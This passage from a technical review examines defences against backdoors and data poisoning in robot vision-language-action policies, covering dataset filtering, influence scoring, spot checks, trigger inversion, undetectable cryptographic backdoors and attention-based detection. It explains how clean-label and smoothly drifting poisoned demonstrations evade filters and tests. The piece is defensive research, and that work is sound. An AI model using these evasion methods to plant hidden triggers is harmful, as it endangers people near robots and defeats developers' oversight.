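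More varied data can remove an accidental cue if it supplies the missing combinations, as the third object did for π0. But it may not remove every cue. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) shows that suppressing one shortcut in image classification can strengthen another. Varied clean data is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, and the planted failure on the industrial arm usually persisted after clean fine-tuning.

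None of these studies tested an accidental cue and a backdoor in the same policy, and the best evidence on accidental cues concerns viewpoints and layouts rather than single objects. How often a cue appears in the demonstrations is irrelevant to FlipVLA, because it alters the weights directly.

A planted dependence is also indistinguishable from an accidental one if the attacker uses clean-label poisoning, in which every demonstration shows a correct action and the attacker controls only what else is in view. If someone put the blue cup beside the soup on purpose, the recordings and any policy trained on them would be the same as if the cup had been there by chance.

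## Can filtering the training data catch poisoned demonstrations?

A filter can catch poisoned demonstrations when the recorded behavior itself looks wrong, such as when the arm puts an object down in an unusual place. It has far less to detect when the behavior looks normal. Direct evidence is also limited, since only one study described here, by Zhou and colleagues, ran a filter on robot-arm demonstrations that contained a physical trigger.

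### What a filter can examine

Instructions are the easiest part of a demonstration to search. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) planted a backdoor in a small open VLA with the word "!Imperio" as its trigger, and listing the words in the dataset would expose the trigger. With a physical trigger, an attacker can keep the original instructions, as in GoBA, so searching them would not reveal the poisoning.

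A physical trigger is visible in the images, but the filter has to pick it out from many other objects without a description of the trigger. An unfamiliar object is weak evidence of poisoning when the data is pooled from many laboratories.

Actions are more compact. A filter can look for sudden jumps in speed, compare the arm's path with other demonstrations of the same task, or check where the arm ended up. *Divide and Repair* (2023), an early example of path comparison, proposes a classifier that uses the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths are when followed in order, and how often the demonstrator visited each state. The aim is to remove the altered parts of a demonstration so the policy can learn from the rest.

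A more expensive approach is to train a policy on the suspect data and then estimate how much each demonstration influenced it.

### Sorting demonstrations by where the arm ends up

Zhou and colleagues tested their filters on tasks in which the robot should put a grocery item, such as a can of soup, in a basket. They prepared three kinds of poisoned demonstrations, in which the robot put a packaged cookie in a new place, put the cookie in the basket, or put the correct item in the new place.

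One filter discards every demonstration that ends more than a set distance from the target position. The other uses k-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into groups, and discards small groups. The table shows counts. The two kinds of demonstration that ended in the new place gave identical results, so they share two columns.

| Filter | New place: poisoned caught | New place: clean discarded | Basket: poisoned caught | Basket: clean discarded |
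|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 20 of 47 | 6 of 10 | 20 of 47 |
| Distance above 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 47 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 47 |
| Distance above 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 47 |
| Distance above 1.0 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 47 |
| K-means | 10 of 10 | 0 of 47 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 47 |

Zhou and colleagues published only percentages. The smallest counts that reproduce all of them are 47 clean and 10 poisoned demonstrations, but only if the false-positive and false-negative columns of their table are swapped. They define the false-positive rate (FPR) as the share of clean demonstrations that the filter calls malicious, and the false-negative rate (FNR) as the share of malicious ones that it calls benign. The accuracy is therefore

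$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{47\,(1-\text{FPR})+10\,(1-\text{FNR})}{57}$$

For k-means and the cookie in the basket, the published table gives an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0%. A filter with those rates would have flagged every demonstration, and its accuracy would be 10/57, or 17.5%. But the published accuracy is 82.5%, or 47/57, which a filter gets by labeling everything benign. The filter caught none of the poisoned demonstrations, despite its seemingly respectable accuracy.

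The strictest distance limit caught six of the ten poisoned demonstrations but also removed 20 clean ones. This is weak evidence of detection, because discarding 26 of the 57 demonstrations at random would catch at least six poisoned ones about a quarter of the time.

The poisoned policy reached the attacker's goal almost as often when the cookie went in the basket (60.1% of rollouts) as when it went to the new place (62.3%).

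Even the perfect scores may not carry over to a real dataset. Ten of the 57 demonstrations were poisoned, or 17.5%, which is about twice the share in the main GoBA experiments, and a single poisoned demonstration per task was enough to make the robot abandon its work. The test doesn't show whether clustering would find one poisoned demonstration among 50. It's also unclear how k-means discarded nothing in the basket case, because sorting points into two groups normally leaves one group smaller. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a rule for keeping both groups, and without one the filter would throw away good demonstrations from every clean dataset.

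Checking whether the instructed task was completed would work better than checking the end position. A demonstration that puts the cookie in the basket leaves the soup on the table, so it would fail this check. Zhou and colleagues reject re-running all demonstrations as too laborious, but in LIBERO the simulator's own success check could check them. For recordings from real robots, someone would have to judge the outcome from the video.

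### When every recorded action is correct

Even checking that each demonstration completes the task fails against clean-label poisoning, because the demonstrator does complete it. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, measured how well this kind of poisoning works in a simulated car-racing game. The policy receives a small color image as input and outputs one of five actions, including accelerating, braking and steering. The researchers added a red square of 3 by 3 pixels to some frames in which the expert driver accelerated and left all the recorded actions unchanged.

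Marking 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, was enough. The table shows averages over ten training runs. The last column gives the share of images containing the trigger for which the policy's output was to accelerate.

| Trigger in the training data | Average score without trigger | Policy accelerates when it sees the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 841 | 30.8% |
| Red square | 839 | 96.5% |
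| Square of random noise | 837 | 80.4% |

The score stayed near normal until the attacker had marked 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames, so ordinary test drives wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

No filter that uses only the recorded actions can detect poisoning that changes only the images. Such a filter computes a score $s(a_1,\dots,a_T)$ from the actions. The attacker changes each pair $(o_t,a_t)$ to $(\tilde o_t,a_t)$, where $\tilde o_t$ is the image with the trigger. This leaves the score unchanged, so the filter discards a poisoned demonstration only if it would also have discarded the original.

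A filter that compared images with actions could do better. About 46% of the frames in the dataset show acceleration. If the red square were unrelated to the action and the frames were independent, the chance that 20 marked frames all showed acceleration would be $0.46^{20}$, or about two in ten million. But the defender would have to test every visible feature, and harmless features would also fail the test. In pooled robot data, most tasks appear in only one laboratory's recordings, so the laboratory's tablecloth predicts the task as reliably as a planted object would.

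Clean-label poisoning can only make a policy take actions that honest demonstrators perform, but those actions can still do harm at the wrong moment. The average score fell only from 833 to 795 when Kalra and colleagues showed the trigger 100 times at random moments, but it fell to −4,732 when they chose moments at which the policy was confident of a different action.

The experiments used a digital patch, a small network and a game with five possible actions. They don't show how reliably a real object could control a robot arm this way, and the researchers didn't test any filter.

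### Deviations that look like normal movement

An attacker who does alter the actions can try to make the changes hard to notice. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2026) replaces abrupt changes with a gradual drift that makes the arm narrowly miss its object. The smooth drift is meant to pass the checks that robot engineers often run for implausible speeds and accelerations.

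In simulation on LIBERO, with one poisoned demonstration per task, a digital patch used as the trigger lowered the policy's success rate by 93.2% relative to its clean success rate of 95.3%.

The evidence that the attack would escape a filter is much weaker. *SilentDrift* supports the claim with a mathematical argument about smoothness, similar-looking training-loss curves and a visual comparison of rollouts. The researchers didn't run a filter on the poisoned data, or show that one would catch a cruder version of the attack that uses a constant offset. The constant offset worked about as well at making the robot fail, so smoothness helps the attack only if someone is checking for jumps.

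The published procedure changes the recorded commands but not the arm's movement in the images, so a filter that compares each command with the movement that follows might detect the mismatch. An attacker could avoid this mismatch by recording a robot as it performs the deviation.

### Scoring demonstrations by their influence

Several methods score robot demonstrations by how useful they are for training. Researchers developed most of them to remove clumsy or redundant recordings, but in principle the same scores could help identify malicious ones.

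An influence function estimates what would happen if a demonstration $\xi$ counted slightly more in training, without retraining the policy:

$$\Psi(\xi)=-\nabla_\theta J^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\xi)$$

Here $J$ measures the policy's performance, $\ell(\xi)$ is the training loss on the demonstration, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases each of them fastest. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training loss. A negative score means that the demonstration worsens the policy's performance.

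*CUPID* uses the average outcome of rollouts as $J$, counting each success as 1 and each failure as −1. The method could trace the bookshelf robot's mistakes to particular demonstrations because the misleading white background was present in the test rollouts and caused failures there. With a backdoor, ordinary test rollouts contain no triggered failures to trace.

Poisoned demonstrations might still get bad scores if they slightly harm ordinary performance. Huang and colleagues found that training updates from clean and poisoned examples mostly conflict, which suggests that such harm could occur. It is unknown whether the effect would stand out from the normal variation between demonstrations, because the CUPID paper doesn't test the method on poisoned data. Clean-label demonstrations would be even harder to identify, because their actions are correct for the task.

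Influence scores look more promising once a robot has misbehaved. In another CUPID experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. The researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, and the policy failed every time because it kept trying to slide the bin. CUPID used only those failures to identify which demonstrations to remove, and the retrained policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of rollouts. If someone had recorded a robot misbehaving in front of a trigger object, the same calculation might identify the poisoned demonstrations. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy.

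*ATHENA* (2026) adapts CUPID's approach to π0. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) instead considers how each demonstration affects the loss on a separate validation set. If that set comes from the same poisoned pool, poisoned demonstrations could look useful because they would help the policy predict the poisoned validation examples.

Other methods score quality without running the policy. *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators* (2025) gives higher scores to datasets whose actions are varied but predictable from what the robot observes, and checks these scores against quality labels from human experts. A skilled attacker's demonstration could score well because the arm moves cleanly and does the same thing whenever the trigger is in view. In the bookshelf experiment, this method scored the more uniform horizontal pulls higher, and those pulls caused the failures.

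### Tests on deliberately faulty data

*IF-CPS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing influence scores on poisoned data by inserting faulty demonstrations into the training data for six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and regulating a building's temperature. The controllers were small networks that took three to eight numbers as input rather than images, and the experiments included no triggers.

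The measure of detection was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty demonstration gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | 5% faulty | 10% faulty | 15% faulty | 20% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Building temperature | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
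| Flying a quadrotor | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The results are erratic, partly because each figure averages only three training runs. In a separate count, the researchers found that 12 to 20 of the 20 faulty demonstrations were among the 30% with the most suspicious scores, depending on the task. With 100 demonstrations in total, removing that 30% would, in the worst case, leave eight faulty ones among the remaining 70. That is 11%, far more than GoBA needs.

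Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, assume that the defender also has a small set of trusted demonstrations. They train a classifier to tell the trusted set from the suspect data, and use its output $d$, the estimated probability that a demonstration is from the trusted set, to weight the demonstration in training:

$$w=\min\Big(2,\;\max\Big(0.001,\;\frac{d}{1-d}\Big)\Big)$$

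If the classifier worked perfectly on a GoBA dataset of 500 clean and 50 poisoned demonstrations, it would give each clean demonstration a weight of about 1 and each poisoned one a weight of about 0.001. The poisoned share of the total weight would then fall from 9.1% to 0.01%.

The researchers tested the method on simulated walking and running robots. They corrupted between 20% and 100% of the data, mostly by adding random noise or shuffling observations, and the method kept over 80% of normal performance with up to 60% of the data corrupted. Random noise is much easier to recognize than a competent demonstration of the wrong task. The good results at 100% corruption are also hard to explain, because the training set then has no clean demonstrations to weight more heavily.

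With camera images, such a classifier might well detect an object that never appears in the trusted set. It would also give low weight to any unpoisoned recording from an unfamiliar kitchen. That might be acceptable for a factory that records all its data at one workstation, but it would undo much of the benefit of pooling data from many places.

### How much trust do shared datasets require?

Bühler and Schutera argue that open-source robotics depends on trusting strangers. Their example is LeRobot, an open library and community platform where people share recordings from inexpensive robot arms. Its community dataset contained 22,900 demonstrations in 481 datasets, with no guarantee that the contributors were honest.

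One experiment used smolVLA, fine-tuned on 320 clean demonstrations to place a Lego brick on a black square with a real arm. Without the trigger word, the policy succeeded about half the time, whether or not the data was poisoned. With the word in the instruction, success was 27.8% for the unpoisoned policy, 6.7% after adding one poisoned demonstration, and zero after adding three. The word alone therefore caused some of the failures. Because the trigger was a word rather than an object, the experiment is better evidence of how little an attacker has to upload than of how physical triggers work.

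These particular demonstrations would be easy to find because the image is frozen for the whole recording and every action is the same fixed joint position. Bühler and Schutera recommend auditing datasets and looking for abnormal movements, but they didn't test either.

Having people watch the recordings can be practical. The LeRobot community dataset has 10.6 million frames, or about 98 hours of video at 30 frames per second. If OpenVLA's 970,000 training demonstrations are as long on average as LeRobot's, watching them would take roughly 4,200 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person.

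Spot-checking the demonstrations takes less time than watching them all. If a reviewer watches a random share $f$ of the demonstrations and $M$ are poisoned, the chance of missing all the poisoned ones is about $(1-f)^M$. Bühler and Schutera estimate that poisoning 1% of the LeRobot data would take about 230 demonstrations. Watching a random 1% of the dataset, about an hour of video, would miss all of them only 10% of the time. Bühler and Schutera leave open whether three poisoned demonstrations would also be enough at that scale. If they were, the same spot check would miss all three 97% of the time.

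This calculation assumes that a viewer can recognize a poisoned demonstration by watching it. That's reasonable for GoBA, where the arm visibly does the wrong task, but not for clean-label poisoning, where the viewer sees a correctly performed task with an extra object on the table.

### What provenance records add

A provenance record states who made a recording, when and on which robot, and lists any later changes. Such records would make spot checks more useful, because a developer who found one malicious demonstration would have reason to remove everything from the same contributor, including recordings that no filter had flagged. The developer could also train policies with and without a suspicious contributor's data and compare how they respond to the objects in it. None of these studies measured how much provenance records help.

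If the robot's own software signed each recording when it was made, a developer could detect later edits to the images or actions. This check would expose the altered files in the car-racing experiment and in DropVLA. It wouldn't expose the poisoned demonstrations in GoBA, which are unedited recordings of an arm doing what its operator wanted. Valid signatures would confirm where those recordings came from but wouldn't reveal that the person who arranged the scene was dishonest.

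Records made at upload can also become less useful when developers generate more data from the uploads. In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines*, Rathbun, Agha and colleagues (2026) studied world models, learned simulators that can turn existing recordings into synthetic ones. They consider directly poisoned demonstrations "trivial to detect via inspection", so their attacker supplies recordings of safe behavior with barely visible changes to the images. The harmful behavior appears only in what the world model generates from them. They planted a complete backdoor this way in a policy trained by reinforcement learning and gave a proof of concept for VLAs. A developer who uses synthetic demonstrations would therefore have to filter those as well as the original uploads.

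## Can testing find a trigger that nobody has named?

Testing can find an unnamed trigger if the trigger is an ordinary object on the tester's list and works in most positions. The number of tests needed rises quickly if the backdoor also depends on where the object stands, how large it is or what else is in view. Finding no trigger among the listed objects doesn't rule out one that nobody thought to list.

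### Why a high success rate doesn't help

If a share $q$ of the test scenes contains the trigger, the measured success rate is

$$S=(1-q)\,s_{\text{clean}}+q\,s_{\text{trig}}$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{trig}}$ are the success rates without and with the trigger. When no test scene contains the trigger, $q$ is zero and $S$ carries no information about $s_{\text{trig}}$.

A rare trigger also barely changes the average success rate. After the bit flips in *FlipVLA*, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.0% of its LIBERO-Spatial rollouts in clean scenes and 9.9% with the red mug in view. If one test scene in 1,000 had contained the mug, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.09 percentage points. A tester therefore has to add objects deliberately and check the results for each one separately.

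### How many rollouts does a search take?

Suppose the tester lists 1,000 plausible objects, one of which is the trigger. Suppose also that exactly one of the $M$ different test scenes sets off the backdoor, and does so every time. Testing $n$ different scenes finds that scene with probability $n/M$. If the tester instead draws scenes at random with replacement, the probability is $1-(1-1/M)^n$, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about $3M$ rollouts.

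| What sets off the backdoor | Possible scenes, $M$ | Rollouts for a 95% chance, no repeats | Rollouts for a 95% chance, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object, anywhere and at any size | 1,000 | 950 | 3,000 |
| The object in one of four positions | 4,000 | 3,800 | 12,000 |
| The object in one of four positions and at one of three sizes | 12,000 | 11,400 | 36,000 |
| Two listed objects together | 499,500 | 475,000 | 1,500,000 |

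At one minute per rollout, 11,400 rollouts would take a real arm 190 hours, and 475,000 would take eleven months without a break. Simulation makes the smaller searches practical. The FlipVLA experiments used 18,500 simulated rollouts per model on LIBERO-Spatial alone.

Which row applies depends on the attack. FlipVLA's red mug worked in all eight positions tested, with the robot's task success never above 9.7%, and it still had a strong effect at half its size. But most of the GoBA policies were sensitive to the trigger's size. To find triggers like the upside-down cup and open drawer that An and colleagues used, testers would need a list of object states as well as objects.

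A backdoor that needs two signals at once takes the most testing to find, but training doesn't always produce a backdoor that requires both. On a cube-sorting dataset, the pose-and-pattern backdoor in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* activated on 79% of test frames with both signals and on none with only part of the trigger. On a pick-and-place dataset, it activated on 43% of frames with both signals and 46% with only part of the trigger, so testing one signal would have exposed it.

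Putting several objects in each scene can greatly reduce the number of rollouts a search needs. FlipVLA's mug still worked as a trigger beside another object. With a red capsule or a red box next to the mug, the policy completed only 2.8% of its tasks. For a backdoor like this one, ten objects per scene would cover the whole list in 100 rollouts, and the tester could then repeatedly halve the group to identify the trigger. But clutter also causes failures by itself, as the distractor benchmarks showed.

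Ordinary failures also complicate testing one object at a time. A policy with a 95% clean success rate would fail about 50 of 1,000 rollouts for reasons unrelated to a trigger. If the tester repeated only the failed tests, two or three objects that aren't triggers would remain after the second round and probably none after the third, for a total of about 1,050 rollouts. But this procedure assumes that the trigger works nearly every time. A trigger that worked in half of the rollouts would produce three failures in a row only about 14% of the time, so the tester would usually rule it out.

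A tester who misses the exact trigger can still find signs of it with objects that resemble it. FlipVLA measured success rates of 65% to 83% with orange mugs. At those rates, a policy would fail at least twice in ten rollouts 53% to 92% of the time. An untampered policy succeeds in about 98% of rollouts with an ordinary distractor, so it would fail at least twice in ten only 2% of the time. Success stayed between 81% and 100% when other red objects replaced the mug, so some of them would have given no warning.

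### What does a run of clean results show?

If $n$ randomly drawn test scenes all go well, the 95% upper limit on the share of such scenes in which the robot misbehaves is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the hidden behavior never appears in 300 rollouts, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1%. That limit covers accidental triggering in scenes like the tested ones, but it is of little use for estimating the risk from an attacker, who can put the trigger on the table at any time.

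For a deliberate backdoor, a more useful question is how far the tests should lower the tester's suspicion. Let $b$ be the probability before testing that the policy has a backdoor, $u$ the probability that its trigger is missing from the list, and $f$ the share of listed scenes tested. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of a backdoor becomes

$$P=\frac{b\,\big(1-(1-u)f\big)}{1-b\,(1-u)f}$$

With $b=10\%$ and $u=30\%$, testing half of the listed scenes lowers the probability to 6.7%, and testing all of them lowers it to 3.2%. More rollouts on the same list can't lower it further. Both starting values are guesses, since nobody has good data for either, but the formula shows that a longer list may help more than repeated tests of a short one.

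### Computing a trigger instead of guessing it

A tester who has the model's weights can try to compute an input that sets off the backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) developed this approach, called trigger inversion, for image classifiers. These classifiers give every image one label from a fixed list, and a typical backdoor makes them give the attacker's label to any image that contains the trigger.

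Changing images of every other kind so that they all get one particular label normally takes a large alteration. For the attacker's label, a small patch is enough, because training has created a shortcut. For each label $y_t$, the method therefore looks for the smallest patch that produces it:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\Big[\ell\big(y_t,\;f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

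Here $X$ is a set of clean images and $f$ is the classifier. The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, and $\Delta$ contains their new colors. The loss $\ell$ is low when $f$ gives the altered images the label $y_t$, and the last term penalizes large masks. After one search per label, the method takes each mask's distance from the median mask size and divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. It flags a label as suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median and this value is above 2.

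All six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested scored above 3, and the matching clean models scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face-recognition model. The search took 14.6 seconds per label on that model, or 5.2 hours in total, and stopping unpromising searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours. For the largest models, a full search could take up to 17 days.

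The computed patch can expose the backdoor even if it doesn't match the attacker's patch. In two of the models, the patch that exposed it was in a different part of the image from the attacker's and less than a sixth of its size.

Later studies found weaknesses in the search even for classifiers. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that it can find a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody has poisoned. For the label "airplane", the computed pattern looked like an airplane. The search can also get stuck and miss a real backdoor. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a backdoor that has no single target label. It scored 1.65 on one image dataset and so passed as clean.

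### Why inversion is harder for robots

A robot policy has no short list of labels. OpenVLA uses 256 bins for each of seven numbers, which gives $256^7$, or about $7\times10^{16}$, possible actions at each step. Searching for one value of one number at a time would take only 1,792 searches, but most robot backdoors don't produce a fixed value. In GoBA, the command that moves the arm toward the box depends on where the arm is. *BadVLA* doesn't specify a target action, which resembles the classifier backdoor that passed as clean. DropVLA looks like the easiest case for inversion because its planted command is always to open the gripper.

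The tester could instead search for any small pattern that makes the robot fail, but Lee and colleagues showed that untampered policies have such patterns too. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports adversarial patches that work against five policies. Cosmos Policy, one of the five, succeeded only about 40% of the time when the patch's position was tied to an object in the scene, and 75% to 91% of the time when the patch lay at a fixed place on the table. Finding such a pattern is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless the same search on a comparable trusted policy finds only much larger patterns.

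Long tasks also make triggers harder to find, because a robot's success depends on hundreds of actions and on the physics of the scene. Neural Cleanse can calculate how each pixel affects a label, but most simulators don't provide the gradients needed to trace a failed grasp back to a pixel. Searching single camera images avoids this problem but may use the wrong images. The poisoned data for DropVLA, for instance, linked the trigger only to steps with a closed gripper, so a search on images from the start of the task could miss it.

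A physical trigger also looks different in every frame. Neural Cleanse places its patch at fixed pixels, but a search for an object would have to adjust its shape, surface and position, and render consistent views for each camera. Larger triggers are harder to recover, according to the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), and a mug near a wrist camera can fill much of the image. If the backdoor needs both an object and a word, a search through images alone may find nothing. *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason such triggers often evade inversion.

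*PolicyCleanse* (2022) adapted inversion to policies trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards instead of demonstrations. The policies controlled simulated ant-like and humanoid bodies, and the trigger was a sequence of movements that the agent observed. Within 2,000 iterations, the search had at least an 11.6% chance of finding a working trigger for the ant and a 36.6% chance for the humanoid, and it found none in clean agents. If repeated searches were independent, reaching a 95% chance of finding a trigger would take up to 25 runs for the ant and 7 for the humanoid. These agents didn't have to recognize objects in camera images, and none of the studies described here tested trigger inversion on a backdoored visuomotor policy.

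### Searching automatically for scenes that cause failure

Other methods need only the policy's behavior. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, start with scenes that differ as much as possible from those already tested. Once they have seen both successes and failures, they train a small model to predict which new scenes will fail. In one version, the next test is the scene with the highest score

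$$\text{score}=\alpha\,p_{\text{fail}}+(1-\alpha)\,d$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure and $d$ the normalized distance to the nearest tested scene. The weight $\alpha$ grows during testing, which moves the search from exploring widely to concentrating on likely failures.

The tests covered four VLAs picking up one of seven objects in simulation. GR00T-N1.6's success rate was 64.4% under baseline testing and 34.7% under the guided search. The method works because ordinary failures cluster, so one failure helps to predict others. A highly selective backdoor produces no related failures for the prediction model to learn from until the trigger appears, and a trigger outside the pool of seven objects would never appear. The orange mugs in FlipVLA suggest that some backdoors do cause partial failures, which could lead a guided search to the trigger.

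*RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) searches for a dangerous place to put an object that the tester has already chosen. The method places a hazard, such as a knife, where the robot usually moves or grasps. After each rollout, it shifts the hazard toward the point where the gripper came closest to it or closed near it. Within ten adjustments, it produced unsafe behavior in 64.9% of episodes for OpenVLA and 95.5% for π0.5, with four other models in between. On a real Franka arm, π0 and π0.5 grasped a knife lying on the target object or knocked over cups in more than 80% of trials.

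This search takes few resources and would help a tester who already suspects a particular object. It would also produce many false alarms, because the policies had no known backdoor and still reached for the knife. To attribute such behavior to a backdoor, the tester would have to show that a trusted policy behaves differently in the same scene. An object's shape can cause similar failures. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) deformed the objects a robot handles until its policy failed, and confirmed some of the failures on real hardware.

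The most efficient way to screen a long list may be to skip rollouts. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) use an image generator to edit new objects, backgrounds or lighting into photos of a robot's workspace. They then compare the policy's internal representation of each edited photo with those of ordinary photos, and count the edited photo as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The predicted success rate is one minus the share of anomalies.

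They checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials covering twelve changes to the scene. The average error was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for another. In one example, changing the table's height by a few centimeters lowered the success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing near the table made little difference. The method correctly ranked the change in height as the greater problem.

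Errors of this size would hide a small effect, but many triggers cause a complete collapse in performance. A tester could edit 1,000 objects into the same photos and run rollouts only for the objects whose images stand out from ordinary ones. This might work against BadVLA, because its triggered images have very unusual representations. It could fail against GoBA if the tester took the ordinary photos from the poisoned training set, because the trigger object would then count as normal. Majumdar and colleagues didn't test backdoored policies, and a generated picture of a mug may differ from the attacker's mug in a detail that the trigger depends on.

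### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better search methods can't solve the problem of finding unnamed triggers in general. They consider a dishonest provider who trains a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the provider can slightly alter any input so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

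Their first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the key. The provider adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier $h$ with outputs $+1$ and $-1$. The new classifier treats one part of its input as a message $m$ and the rest as a signature $\sigma$:

$$\tilde h(m,\sigma)=\begin{cases}-h(m,\sigma) & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ \;\;\,h(m,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

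Finding even one input on which the two classifiers differ would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist, and much of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. The result holds for any classifier. Trigger inversion fails as well as random testing, because reading the weights doesn't help anyone forge a signature. An inspector might still notice that the network contains a signature check.

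The second construction also hides the backdoor from inspectors, but this has been proven only for simple networks, with one hidden layer whose random weights stay fixed during training. The provider runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the first layer's weights. No efficient algorithm can then distinguish the resulting network from one trained without tampering, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices are hard to solve. A second version instead assumes that a problem about finding hidden structure in random data is hard.

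The theory implies that no efficient test of behavior can certify that an arbitrary robot policy from an untrusted provider has no backdoor. The backdoors in current robot experiments may still be detectable. VLAs are deep networks trained by gradient descent, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their second construction as a proof of concept, leaving open whether it extends to this kind of training. Someone who can only upload demonstrations also has no obvious way to build a signature check into the policy.

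Some real backdoors are easier to find than the theory's worst case. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an audit of small language models that needs no poisoned examples and never runs the suspect model. The audit compares the suspect model's weights with those of the base model, using a few ordinary fine-tuned versions for calibration. The result doesn't contradict the proofs, because the attacker in that study used ordinary fine-tuning and no cryptography.

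Physical triggers also lack much of the secrecy that the proofs depend on. There are far too many possible signatures to search, but a trigger chosen from 12,000 combinations of object, position and size is equivalent to a secret of less than 14 bits. Making the trigger work from many angles and in changing light makes it even easier to find, because more test scenes will set it off. A printed code could in principle put a full signature in the camera image, but the policy would have to read the code reliably and verify the signature, and none of these robot studies built such a backdoor.

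Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a defense that doesn't require finding the trigger. It averages the model's outputs over several copies of the input, each with different random noise added. This cancels any backdoor whose changes to the input are small compared with the noise. A mug on the table changes the image too much for this to work, and enough noise to hide the mug would probably also hide the object the robot is supposed to grasp.

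## Can looking inside the policy reveal a trigger?

Internal activations can reveal where a trigger is while it is in the camera's view. Two defenses, Bera and TrustVLA, locate the trigger this way without needing a description of it, then remove it from the image. Finding a trigger before it appears is much harder. Researchers can split a policy's activations into thousands of features, but none of the studies described here has found a planted trigger that way.

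### Attention moves to the trigger

VLAs are built from transformers, networks in which each token collects information from other tokens. The attention weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much token $i$ takes from token $j$:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad \text{output}_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j$$

The network computes the vectors $q$, $k$ and $v$ from the tokens, and $d$ is the number of entries in $q$ and $k$. The weights for each token $i$ add up to 1. An attention map displays these weights as colors over the image, for instance to show which patches supply information to the word "soup".

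Zhou and colleagues made attention maps for OpenVLA with an instruction to put alphabet soup in a basket. In an unpoisoned policy, the attention of the word "soup" didn't shift when a packaged cookie appeared. In a policy poisoned with GoBA, it moved from the soup to the cookie and stayed there even when the arm dropped the cookie and tried again. In a rollout where the attack failed, the attention was first split between the two objects, then faded from the cookie as the gripper moved toward the soup.

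The maps fit the idea that training linked the cookie to the hidden behavior, but they are a few examples from a single layer. They also don't show that attention to the cookie caused the movement. The image changes as the arm moves, and attention changes with it, so the fading in the failed attack may result from the arm's approach to the soup.

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the output, while a token with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 1.0. Later layers can amplify or cancel either contribution. Fu and colleagues also point out that ordinary task objects can stand out in the attention maps of clean models. To show that an object causes an action, researchers have to remove the object from the image, leave everything else alone and see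 whether the action changes.

Attention maps of trigger-free images don't help an inspector find a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows maps from a backdoored model that answers questions about pictures. On trigger-free images, the model attended to much the same regions as a model without the backdoor. When the trigger was in the top left corner, it attended to both the trigger and the regions that mattered for the question.

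### Bera: masking abnormal tokens

*When Attention Betrays* (Li et al., February 2026) compared attention maps of clean and triggered images at different depths of the vision encoder. The maps looked alike in the shallow layers, but in the deep layers attention moved from the task objects to the trigger. The GoBA maps show a shift in the first layer. Both findings can be right because the word "soup" is processed only in the language model, whose first layer comes after the whole vision encoder.

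Their defense, Bera, starts by learning what normal image tokens look like. It takes a fifth of the available successful rollouts and computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the token vectors in the encoder's last layer. Each token $b_j$ of a new image then gets the score

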